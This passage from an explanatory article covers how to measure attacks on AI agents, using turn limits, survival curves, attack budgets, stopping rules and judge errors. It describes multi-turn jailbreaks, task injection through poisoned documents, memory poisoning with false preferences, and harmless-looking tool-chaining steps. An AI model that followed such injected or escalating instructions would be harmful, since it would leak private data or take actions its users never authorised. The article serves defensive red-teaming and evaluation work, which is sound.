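Opus 4.5's survival in 24 scenarios does not prove that agents had improved since the spring. It faced about 320 attempts per scenario, while the average model in the earlier challenge faced roughly 1,900. The arena's one-turn limit and concealment rule also made it harder for attacks to succeed.

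Successes in the arena grew roughly in proportion to attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that more effort always produced more successes, with no sign of a plateau. But the count includes repeated successes in the same scenario, so it could keep rising even if participants broke no new scenarios. For some models it rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a strong method and were reusing it. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

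Success rates per attempt in a contest can even make a defended agent look weaker than an undefended one. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 12.8% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 32.5% succeeded with an injection detector in place. The detector probably did not make the agent weaker. Different people may have attacked the two setups, or the same people may have applied what they had already learned.

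Agents have since become much harder to break with attacks collected in these contests. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025), one of the organisers of the 2025 challenge, already credited recent models with "incredible progress". Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks transferred from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Gray Swan keeps adding new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the arena up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agents.

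### Whether enough adaptation breaks everything

If an attacker who can adapt without limit eventually breaks every agent, a test with such an attacker gives every agent the same result. The 2025 challenge came close to this, and its yes-or-no verdicts could not have helped anyone choose between the 22 models. But every real test has a limited budget, and within that limit agents can differ widely. Kurakin and colleagues' results show this for two attackers:

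| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

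(These are shares of scenarios broken. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the Gemini models' external safeguards and used harmless goals, so the rates do not predict how often attackers would cause harm through a finished product.)

With the weaker attacker, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.6 Flash differ by 62 points, but Argon looks unbreakable. The stronger attacker exposes Argon's weakness, but with 320 attempts the two older models differ by only five points. A tester who doesn't know how strong an agent is should therefore use at least two attackers and report results at several budgets. The defenders rank in broadly the same order in all three columns, which suggests that a comparison between them can hold even when a change of attacker changes the percentages.

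Adaptive tests can also distinguish between defences on the same model. In a contest that Jain and colleagues organised, teams wrote different protective code around one small open model. Attackers' success rates within ten attempts ranged from 8.5% to 32.2% across the entries, excluding two that often crashed. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling agents to distrust later text that contradicted the original task. With Opus as the attacker, successes fell from 23 of 90 runs to none in two scenarios that relied on faked authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

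The objection is right that a low success rate under adaptive attack may rise with more attempts. Argon's rate more than doubled between 150 and 320 attempts, and Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also give a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini. But the effort required matters even if every agent can eventually be broken. Without a defence, the median successful search took 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini, so a provider that bans suspicious accounts has more than four times as many chances to notice an attack on GPT-5 Mini.

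## Setting the turn limit

After a message fails, an attacker can start a new session or send another message in the same one. The turn limit caps how many messages the attacker can send in each session. If the limit is too low, a test can record zero successful attacks against an agent that would fail in most longer conversations, and running more sessions with the same limit will not reveal the mistake.

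### Why an attack can need several turns

Some attacks need several turns to build up context. Jiang and colleagues describe a user who claims to be preparing an audit and spends four turns on plausible questions about email rules. In the fifth turn, the user asks the agent to delete messages from every mailbox in the organisation, which the agent would have refused to do at the start. A test limited to four turns would end before that request.

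Other attacks split the goal into steps that each look harmless. Creating a file, adding text to it, looking up an address and sending an email are all normal work for an assistant. If the agent takes one step per turn, an attack made up of these four steps needs at least four turns, however well the attacker words each message.

An attacker can also plant content early and use it later. Agents with long-term memory save facts about their users, so a false "preference" hidden in a document may change what the agent does in a later session. If the tester wipes the memory between sessions, this attack can't work. A tester who wants to include it has to keep the memory and count the planting and the later use as one attempt.

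Long conversations are easiest for a malicious user, who can keep sending messages. An outsider gets several turns only if the agent replies to their messages or opens several poisoned pages during one task.

### The turn limit as censoring

Suppose the tester ends a session with the email assistant after five turns, and the stranger has not obtained the private message. The result shows only that the stranger had not succeeded by turn five. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and they have standard methods for it from medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study ends.

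Let h(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds at turn t if it has not succeeded before. This is the hazard at turn t. The chance that the agent is still unbroken after turn t is the survival probability S(t):

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The chance of success by turn t is 1 − S(t). This is the same formula as for an attacker who learns between attempts, with turns in place of attempts.

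To estimate h(t), the tester divides the number of successes at turn t by the number of attempts still running when that turn began. Multiplying the values of 1 − h(t) up to each turn gives the Kaplan–Meier curve, which *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) describes for patients. An attempt that ends early for an unrelated reason counts only until it ends.

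In the following example, a tester makes 100 attempts on the email assistant, each limited to ten turns. No attempt succeeds before turn 6. After turn 7, a server fault cuts off 20 of the attempts that are still running.

| Turn | Attempts running | Successes | Hazard | Success by this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 100 | 8 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 7 | 92 | 9 | 9.8% | 17.0% |
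| 8 | 63 | 7 | 11.1% | 26.2% |
| 9 | 56 | 6 | 10.7% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 10.0% | 40.7% |

A test with a limit of five turns would have found no successes, even after 10,000 attempts, because the true success rate per attempt is zero at that limit. Methods that forecast success at larger numbers of attempts would not help either, since they all assume the same limit.

The success rate also depends on how the tester treats the 20 interrupted attempts. It is 35% if they count as failures and 44% if they are left out. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 41% uses the seven turns that each of them completed, but it assumes that the interruptions were unrelated to the attacker's chances of success. That assumption probably holds for server faults, but it fails when attackers give up on hopeless conversations.

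Published tests often report the average number of turns to success, which is a poor guide to the right limit because it leaves out failed attempts and so depends on the limit the tester chose. In the example, the average is 7.7 turns with a limit of ten and 6.5 with a limit of seven. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses the restricted mean survival time, which includes the censored attempts. It is the area under the survival curve up to the limit, or the average number of turns the agent lasts within that limit. For the email assistant, it is 9.1 turns out of ten.

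*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model first answered a factual question correctly, then faced up to eight follow-up messages pushing it to change its answer, which is a much milder failure than a jailbreak. In a held-out set of 140 conversations, the model changed its answer in 88, at turn 5.7 on average. At least a fifth of those failures must have come after turn 5, so a five-turn test would have missed them.

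Conversation length can also confound explanations of why some attempts succeed. *PsychoPass* (2026) analyses 7,525 jailbreak attempts with a limit of eight turns. The successful ones took 3.3 turns on average, while every failure lasted exactly eight, because the attacker stopped only on success or at the limit. Anything that grows with length, such as the total amount of text, therefore separates failures from successes almost perfectly without causing either. Li and colleagues may have run into this problem. One of their models predicted which conversations would reach turn eight with practically no error, which seems too accurate for a real forecast. Its inputs included totals over the whole conversation, which reveal its length.

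### AgentLAB

AgentLAB, which Jiang and colleagues published in February 2026, is the broadest test of long attacks on agents. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, including an office workspace and a web shop. One language model plans each attack, a second carries it out and revises it in response to the agent's behaviour, and a third judges whether it succeeded.

AgentLAB covers five types of attack, each with its own turn limit. In intent hijacking, a malicious user persuades the agent to carry out a harmful task. In tool chaining, the user gets it to complete such a task through steps that look harmless. The other three work through content the agent reads. Objective drifting gradually changes the agent's goal, task injection adds a harmful task to the user's own, and memory poisoning plants false preferences. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

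| Attack | Turn limit | Qwen-3 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 7 | 78.1% | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | 20 | 96.3% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | 15 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | 5 | 93.1% | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | 12 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

(Jiang and colleagues give GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9%, but its five rates average 60.2%. Developers have since replaced all of these models.)

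Tool chaining had the highest turn limit and also the highest success rate against every model in the table. The limit can't fully explain its success, since objective drifting had 15 turns and did badly against Gemini and Claude. But because each attack had a different limit, the table does not show which attack is strongest for a given number of turns.

Jiang and colleagues also compared task injection with a one-shot attack:

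| Agent | Task injection, up to 5 turns | One-shot attack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 86.8% | 50.7% | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 2.08% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 62.5% | 17.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 93.1% | 81.9% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1% | 41.0% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The tenfold increase on GPT-5.1 does not measure the effect of extra turns alone. The one-shot attack is a fixed message from AgentDojo that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first. The longer attack uses different text, which GPT-5.1 wrote for each case using past successes as examples. The published procedure also lets the attacker rewrite the text and run the agent again after a failure, for up to five rounds, so some of the successes may come from retries. To isolate the effect of turns, Jiang and colleagues would have needed to give the same adaptive attacker a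 limit of one turn.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 144 cases, so the difference on Gemini would be about three cases, which could easily be chance. Claude's two scores of zero show only that it resisted one fixed message and one kind of attack with up to five turns. Attacks on the same model succeeded in 73.3% of the tool chaining cases, where the attacker was the user and had 20 turns.

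When Jiang and colleagues varied the turn limit for GPT-4o and Qwen-3, attack success rose with every increase. The success rate of task injection on GPT-4o rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five, with little sign of levelling off. On Qwen-3, the success rate levelled off at about 90% by turn three. A limit of three would therefore have been enough for Qwen-3 but would have understated the risk for GPT-4o.

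Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of optimisation steps, in which the attacker rewrites text that has not worked. Extra steps raised the success rate more slowly than extra turns did, and they conclude that turns matter more. But the comparison favours turns, because the success rate with zero turns has to be 0%, while an attack with zero optimisation steps can already succeed. A turn and an optimisation step may also take different numbers of queries. A fairer comparison would start both curves from the same working attack and measure the gain per query.

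AgentLAB shows that spreading an attack over many turns helps to hide it when each message looks innocent. The Llama Guard filter barely affected intent hijacking, which uses such messages, and success on GPT-5.1 fell only from 59.8% to 55.4%. But a classifier that searched tool results for hidden instructions cut the success rate of task injection from 93.1% to 6.9% on Qwen-3 and from 21.5% to 2.8% on GPT-5.1. The instructions were apparently still easy to recognise after the attacker had divided them between several documents.

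### More turns or just more tries

A five-turn attack gives the attacker five chances to get a harmful response, so it might do no better than five separate one-turn attempts. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated jailbreaking attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. If all the requests were equally hard, five independent one-turn attempts at 35% each would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%. Requests of unequal difficulty would lower that figure, so the conversation may have helped somewhat, but we can't tell from these two percentages alone.

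The same calculation gives a different result for GPT-5.1 in AgentLAB. At 2.08% per attempt, five independent repeats of the one-shot message would succeed in at most 10% of cases, less than half of the 21.5% that Jiang and colleagues measured. Repeating that message therefore can't account for the gain, although a better message might.

Many other comparisons change the attack along with the number of turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single prompts with the same harmful aims, but a separate program wrote the single prompts. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by allowing one-turn attacks about as many queries as five-turn attacks. Without similar query limits, a higher success rate may reflect only a larger search budget, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out.

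Attacks with the same turn limit can send different numbers of queries to the target model. In one experiment in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026), an attack called X-Teaming averaged 17 queries over fewer than five turns, while another, ActorBreaker, averaged six over about the same number of turns.

There is good evidence that many successes come early. *PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacking model with a reward that shrank with each turn it took. Over 543 harmful requests, its median success came on the first turn against all four target models, and success levelled off by turn five. In *AMT-X* (2026), the median was two turns, with a limit of 15. Three of the four successes in *ADVERSA* (2026) came in the first round, though that test had only 15 conversations.

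The attackers in these results gained little from long conversations, but other attackers may differ. The PsychJail attacker learned to succeed early because its reward favoured early success. Stronger targets can also take more turns to jailbreak. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) tested jailbreaks that combine text and images, with a limit of about ten turns. Its main attack needed three to four turns on average against small open models and five to eight against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

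Single-turn results can also be a poor guide to which model is safer. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models for Cisco, which sells security products. The models ranked in a different order in single-turn tests than in multi-turn tests. According to Cisco, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with one turn and from 7.89% to 88.30% with several turns. If an extra turn were just another try, the order should have stayed roughly the same, unless the models differ a lot in how evenly their weaknesses are spread.

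Staying in one session can even hurt the attacker, as it did when Jain and colleagues let the defending agents remember earlier exchanges. A refused request stays in the context and may make the agent more likely to refuse later ones.

A tester can measure the difference by giving one attacker the same number of queries in two conditions. In the first, the attacker holds a single ten-turn conversation. In the second, it makes ten one-turn attempts and remembers all the responses, but the agent doesn't. If the success rates are about equal, the turns are mainly retries, and the tester can use a low turn limit with more attempts. Separate attempts can't replace a long conversation for attacks that change something outside the conversation, such as a file or a stored preference, because resetting the agent's environment undoes the earlier steps.

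### Finding an attack and repeating it

Wei and colleagues asked how much of a successful conversation the attacker needed. They took the attacker's last few messages, sent them unchanged in a new session, and let the target model write new responses. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that gets the same score from the judge as the whole conversation.

For attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon averaged about 50% to 60% of the original length. In the largest test, with 1,500 harmful requests, 111 attacks succeeded on turn five, and their effective horizon averaged 51%. For two-turn attacks, the averages of 73% and 68% imply that the last message alone was enough in more than half of cases.

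In one five-turn example, the judge's scores were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, where 5 counts as a success. In a new session, the last message alone scored 4, and the last two together scored 5. The first three turns were unnecessary for repeating the attack, but they may have taught the attacker what to say in the last two. Wei and colleagues also distinguish between discovering an attack and repeating it. This matters when choosing a limit, because an attacker who has to discover the weakness during the conversation needs all five turns, while someone who copies the attack from a website needs two. *M2S* (2025) shortens attacks further by rewriting a whole conversation as a single prompt.

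The figure of one half is probably somewhat too low. Wei and colleagues tried each possible length and kept the shortest that worked, so a short version that worked by chance lowers the average. They suggest repeating each replay to get a more reliable estimate. The targets, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, were much weaker than current commercial models. The attacks were also jailbreaks of chat models, and an agent attack that creates a file in turn one and sends it in turn four could probably be shortened less.

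For the email assistant, the result suggests two tests. In the first, the attacker gets a high turn limit and looks for a conversation that works, which estimates how hard the weakness is to find. In the second, the tester takes the shortest version that still works and replays it many times in fresh sessions to find out how reliable it is. This estimates how dangerous the weakness becomes after someone publishes it.

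### Cutting a long conversation short

Counting the successes by turn three in a log of ten-turn conversations saves the money a separate three-turn test would cost, but it understates what an attacker limited to three turns could do. The attacker in the log was planning for ten turns and may have spent the first three on small talk. An attacker who knows there are only three turns would make the harmful request sooner.

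In the example from Wei and colleagues, the attempt fails with a score of 2 out of 5 if a tester cuts the conversation off after two turns. But the attacker's last two messages from the same conversation, sent on their own, score 5, so stopping at turn two misses a successful two-turn attack.

The success rate at an earlier turn of a long log is therefore a lower bound for an attacker who plans well for the shorter limit, though a hurried attacker could do worse if asking too early makes the agent suspicious. Conversations in which the attacker expected five turns also provide little evidence about turns six to 15, because that attacker had already tried the direct approach. A tester who needs results for several limits should run the attacker separately at each one and tell it the limit every time.

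The measured success rate also depends on which turns the judge scores. Some tests score only the last response, so they can miss a jailbreak that succeeded earlier in the conversation. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) measured how often this happens across five target models. For an attack called SEMA, 11% to 31% of conversations that contained a successful jailbreak ended on a response that the same judge scored as a failure. For another attack, TRACE, the range was 4% to 8%. When a test scores only the last response, raising the turn limit can lower the measured success rate.

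Scoring every turn avoids the problem, but the judge's false alarms add up over turns as they do over attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 26% of harmless 30-turn conversations, so someone should check the flagged turns.

### Turn limits in auditing tools

Many testers use an auditing tool instead of writing their own attack loop. One of the best known is Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic, which has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic handed the project to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Petri tests for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 instead of recording a success or failure.

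In each turn, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, an auditor model reads the target's latest output and prepares the next message or an invented tool result, and the target responds. The audit runs until the auditor ends it or reaches the turn limit. Because the auditor supplies the tool results, an agent that calls many tools can use up most of the turns on them. A 30-turn audit of such an agent may contain only a handful of messages from the simulated user.

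Safety Research's *Solver*, which documents an earlier version, gives a default limit of 15 turns, while Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* gives 30. Anyone who reruns an old audit with the current defaults doubles the limit, perhaps without noticing. The current version can include the limit in the auditor's instructions so that it can plan. But a running count, such as "turn 5 of 30", is off by default, and an auditor that loses count may run out of turns before it makes its main request.

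Petri also lets the auditor roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The abandoned branch is removed from the target's context but stays in the auditor's, so the auditor can use what it learned there in the next attempt. Two audits with the same turn limit can therefore be very different tests. One auditor might hold a single long conversation, while another might try the same opening five times with different follow-ups.

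A tester who wants to measure the effect of conversation length should turn rollback off. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) turned it off and set a limit of 30 turns, so each transcript contains a single conversation. An audit with rollback on is closer to how a persistent attacker behaves, but the tester has to report the number of branches as well as the number of turns.

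There is some evidence that the limit can change an audit's conclusion. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, trained versions of GPT-4.1 on the same data with and without a filter for harmful examples, then audited them with Petri, where higher scores mean more worrying behaviour. With a limit of 30 turns, the version trained on unfiltered data scored 0.13 points above the original model and the filtered version 0.09 above it. With a limit of ten, the order reversed, with 0.26 for the unfiltered version and 0.31 for the filtered one.

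Chen and colleagues advise against reading this as a true reversal. The ten-turn audits did not cover all the versions evenly, and the difference at 30 turns was too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that short conversations may not put enough pressure on a model to bring out what it learned in training, but they did not test this. The result justifies little more than running an audit at two limits before relying on a small difference.

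A high turn limit does not make up for a weak auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditing system that uses a specially trained auditor to attack real command-line agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of ANCHOR's tasks. When the researchers gave the same tasks to Petri, another auditing system, with a stronger auditor model than it had used before, Haiku still refused 82.6% of them. Part of this gap may come from the tools, which were simulated in Petri and real in ANCHOR.

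### Choosing a limit when success is still rising

The product may already limit the number of turns. If the email assistant closes every session after eight exchanges, the tester has no reason to test a ninth, unless the assistant's memory carries over to the next session. If the product has no such cap, the tester can start with a pilot test at a high limit and examine the hazard in the final turns.

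Wei and colleagues gave attackers five turns on each of 159 harmful requests, then continued the failed conversations for up to five more. (They gained more by restarting from an earlier point in the conversation than by continuing, but that concerns when to abandon an attempt.) The table compares turns 1 to 5 with turns 6 to 10. The columns for turns 6 to 10 give the share of the remaining requests on which the attacker succeeded.

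| Target | X-Teaming, turns 1–5 | X-Teaming, turns 6–10 | ActorBreaker, turns 1–5 | ActorBreaker, turns 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 9.5% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 15.3% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 13.3% | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 3.7% | 13.2% | 12.3% |

ActorBreaker's total against Gemini rose from 26.4% to 46.5% in the second five turns. The attack did as well in those turns as in the first five, so a limit of five was clearly too low for that pairing. X-Teaming's results against Muse-Glimmer were levelling off, and a tester could reasonably have stopped at five. The right limit therefore depends on the attack as well as the agent, and a tester who uses two attacks may need a different limit for each.

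The hazard can fall because the easy requests drop out first, so a falling hazard does not prove that later turns are useless. A steady or rising hazard is easier to interpret because it means the attacker is still succeeding on later turns. In that case the tester should double the limit and measure the hazard again, much as Carlini and colleagues doubled the number of steps in attacks on image classifiers.

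Doubling the limit more than doubles the cost, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. Suppose each exchange adds 2,000 tokens and the model costs $8 per million input tokens. Ignoring the cost of output, five turns cost $0.24, ten cost $0.88 and 30 cost $7.44. Suppose also that the hazard in the email example stays at 10% after turn ten. The price of one 30-turn attempt then buys three very different tests:

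- 31 attempts of five turns each, which never succeed.
- Eight attempts of ten turns each, which succeed at least once with 98% probability if they are independent.
- One attempt of 30 turns, which succeeds with 93% probability.

The limit has to be high enough for the attack to start working, but past a certain point the money is better spent on fresh attempts. If an attempt with limit T costs c(T), a budget of B pays for B/c(T) attempts, and they all fail with probability S(T)^(B/c(T)). The best limit is the one that makes this as small as possible, which means choosing T to maximise:

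−log S(T) / c(T)

In the example, the maximum is at 10 or 11 turns. It would come later if the provider discounted rereading stored text, as some do. It would also come later if the provider banned accounts after a failed attempt, because the attacker would want to get as much as possible out of each conversation. The calculation assumes that every attempt follows the same curve. If some scenarios need 20 turns and others need three, the tester should draw a separate curve for each group, because attacks on the slow scenarios would never succeed under a limit that suits the average one.

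Sometimes the success rate is still rising at the highest turn limit the tester can run. The tester can then claim only that the attacker reached a certain success rate within, say, 30 turns, and should report how many attempts were still running when the limit cut them off. If the product allows longer conversations, its operator can cap sessions at 30 turns to match the test, though the cap will do little against an attacker who can continue the attack in a new session.

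## When to end or abandon a run

A turn limit ends a single attempt, but a tester also needs a rule for ending the whole run. Most testers stop at the first success or when the budget runs out. Some also abandon runs that look hopeless. A judge's mistake can also end a run too early.

### Stopping at the first success

Once the email assistant has forwarded the private message, further attempts on that scenario cannot change ASR@k, which depends only on which attempt succeeded first. If it was attempt 37, the run counts as a failure for ASR@10 and a success for ASR@100. Runs with a budget of 200 therefore give every value of ASR@k up to k = 200.

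Stopping at the first success saves the most money on weak agents. With a budget of 200 attempts, a scenario with a 10% success rate per attempt uses ten attempts on average, one with a 1% rate uses 87, and one with a 0.1% rate uses 181. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the 945 runs used 13,189 of the 14,175 attempts allowed. Stopping early saved only 7% of the attempts, because almost nine in ten runs never succeeded.

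A tester who stops at the first success gives up most of the information about the success rate per attempt. Suppose attacks on two scenarios both first succeed on the third attempt. Over 200 attempts, one might have succeeded 120 times and the other only once. An operator whose 100,000 agents will all read the same web page needs to know which case applies.

### The error in dividing one by n

It is tempting to estimate the per-attempt rate p by dividing one by n, the number of the attempt that succeeded. If the first success came at attempt 20, the estimate would be 5%. The probability that the first success comes at attempt n is p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), if p stays constant. If the run can continue for as long as it takes, the average estimate is:

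average of 1/n = p × (−ln p) / (1 − p)

This is always higher than p, and the relative error grows as p falls:

| True rate per attempt | Average of 1/n | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 26% | 2.6 times |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 6.9 times |

When the true success rate is 1%, one run in 100 succeeds at its first attempt and gives an estimate of 100%. That run alone adds a full percentage point to the average estimate, and all the other runs raise it further. Capping the number of attempts hardly helps. With a true rate of 0.1% and at most 200 attempts per run, the average estimate is still 0.57%, even if the tester records zero for every run that fails.

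Hughes and colleagues revised their forecasts by using 1/n as the success rate for each broken request and assuming low but positive rates for the unbroken ones. The revision reduced the forecasting error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text from 3.3 to 0.9 points, but it overestimated the success of image attacks on the same model by 32 points. They blame the overestimate on the rates they assumed for the unbroken requests, though the upward bias in 1/n may also have contributed.

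Dividing total successes by total attempts can give the opposite error. Suppose half the scenarios have a success rate of 50% and half have 1%, for an average of 25.5%. Runs that stop at the first success take an average of two attempts in the easy half and 100 in the hard half. The pooled rate is then about 2%, because nearly all the attempts come from hard scenarios.

### Stopping after r successes

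A better method is to continue until the attack has succeeded r times, with r chosen in advance. If that takes n attempts, the estimate is:

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

In *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, Mendo (2010) traces this method to a 1945 paper by Haldane. The last attempt in such a run is a success by design, so it carries no information about the rate, and the formula leaves it out of the counts of successes and attempts. The estimate then equals p on average, provided p is constant and r is at least 2. With r = 1, the formula would give zero for every run longer than one attempt.

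If the third success against the email assistant comes at attempt 241, the estimate is 2/240, or 0.83%. Dividing 3 by 241 would give 1.24%.

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a single run. According to Mendo, when r is at least 3, the mean squared error divided by p² is at most 1/(r − 2). The square root of that ratio is the typical error as a share of the true rate, p. The costs below assume 20 cents per attempt and a true rate of 1%.

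| Successes required | Typical error, at most | Average attempts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 300 | $60 |
| 6 | 50% | 600 | $120 |
| 11 | 33% | 1,100 | $220 |
| 27 | 20% | 2,700 | $540 |

These limits hold for any success rate, so the tester can choose r without knowing how secure the agent is. But the tester can't know in advance how many attempts the run will take, and it would never end if no attempt could succeed. A practical rule therefore also sets a maximum of M attempts. If the run reaches M attempts with c successes, where c < r, the estimate is c/M. Estimates from the combined rule are still right on average, and the position of the first success in each run can still be used to calculate ASR@k.

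None of this works if the attacker learns during the run, because p changes. The tester can instead stop at the first success, save the message that worked, and measure its reliability separately by resending it.

### False alarms from the judge

Since a judge's false alarms add up over attempts, one of them can easily end a run by mistake. With independent errors on 0.5% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one in 200 attempts is:

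1 − 0.995^200 = 63%

A test with 30 unbreakable scenarios would therefore report about 19 of them as broken. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% per scenario, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,900 harmless responses. A second check that catches 95% of the judge's false alarms would be enough.

Checking flagged responses after the run has ended only partly corrects for the judge's false alarms. Suppose an attack on a scenario has a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, so that 200 attempts would break it 33% of the time. With the same judge, a false alarm often ends the run before the first real success. If a person later reclassifies those alarms as failures, the measured rate is 22% instead of 33%. The second check has to happen during the run, and the run has to continue if the alarm was false.

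Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that its false alarms followed a few patterns, so they added automatic checks. A response could end a run only if it had more than 50 words and differed from the original request by more than eight words. They also excluded responses with phrases showing that the model was trying to decode the scrambled request instead of answering it. People then reviewed every response that passed.

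Rules like these suit long answers to harmful questions, but a 50-word minimum would miss an agent that leaks a password in one line. For the email assistant, searching the tool log for the right address and text is more reliable.

### What three judges agree on

*MT-JailBench* tested how much the judge affects the results of five multi-turn attacks. It first scored each attack with the attack's own judge, then counted a success only if three different judges agreed. All three were GPT-4o with different instructions. Two gave yes-or-no verdicts, and one used a five-point scale.

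| Attack | GPT-4o, attack's judge | GPT-4o, all three | GPT-5, attack's judge | GPT-5, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

The success rate of Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with harmless requests and escalates gradually, falls from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o, taking it from third place to last. Chain of Attack loses its lead. Those two attacks came with the yes-or-no judges. When each of the three judges scored the attacks alone, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate under Chain of Attack's judge was less than half its rate under its own judge. *MT-JailBench* suggests that judges can be overfitted to the attacks they were written for.

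The lower figures may be too low, because one overly strict judge is enough to exclude a real success and the comparison has no human labels to settle disagreements. An attack that stops as soon as its own judge accepts a response also loses the chance to get one that all three would accept, so the 17.6% may understate what Foot-in-the-Door could achieve if it had to meet the stricter standard from the start.

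Two scoring programs can also give different results for the same runs. Jain and colleagues rescored their 945 runs with a broader program that searched the whole output, including refusals, for protected text. Successes rose from 108 to 152. Those against Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 25 to 48, and those against GPT-5.4 from 30 to 34, so Opus went from slightly safer than GPT-5.4 to less safe. Most of the extra successes came from two scenarios, and in some the model had only repeated text the attacker supplied. A tester should read a sample of the runs that the programs scored differently before ranking the models.

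Rescoring also can't recover attempts that never took place. In 13 of the 945 runs, the live program stopped on an event that did not meet the final criterion. The overall success rate is 11.4% if none of those runs would have succeeded later, and 12.8% if all of them would have. Reporting both figures, as Jain and colleagues do, is a simple way to show how much the early stops could affect the success rate.

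### Replaying a successful attack

When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the text prompts worked 30% of the time, the images 25% and the audio 15%. They put the overall rate at about 20%. At temperature zero, most text prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed.

One failed replay is weak evidence that the original success wasn't real. If an attack works 20% of the time, a tester needs 14 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it work again. Replays are also a poor test of the judge, since a judge that misreads one response may misread a similar one in the same way. To find out whether the attack succeeded, someone should read the original response or check what the agent did. The tester can then use replays to measure how often the attack succeeds. They should leave the original success out of that rate, because they chose the prompt for having worked.

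Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful runs three times each against the model originally attacked. The attack succeeded in 125 of 186 replays, or 67% (95% confidence interval 58% to 76%). The rate was 44% for Opus 4.6, 69% for GPT-5.4 and 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 67% is not directly comparable with the 20% from Hughes and colleagues. In each replay, Jain and colleagues went through the run's whole series of messages, one per fresh session, until one succeeded, so earlier messages that had failed the first time could succeed on replay. Across all the replays, including those against other models, a series took about seven messages on average. The last message alone would probably have worked less often. A tester who wants to know how dangerous one published message would be should replay only that message.

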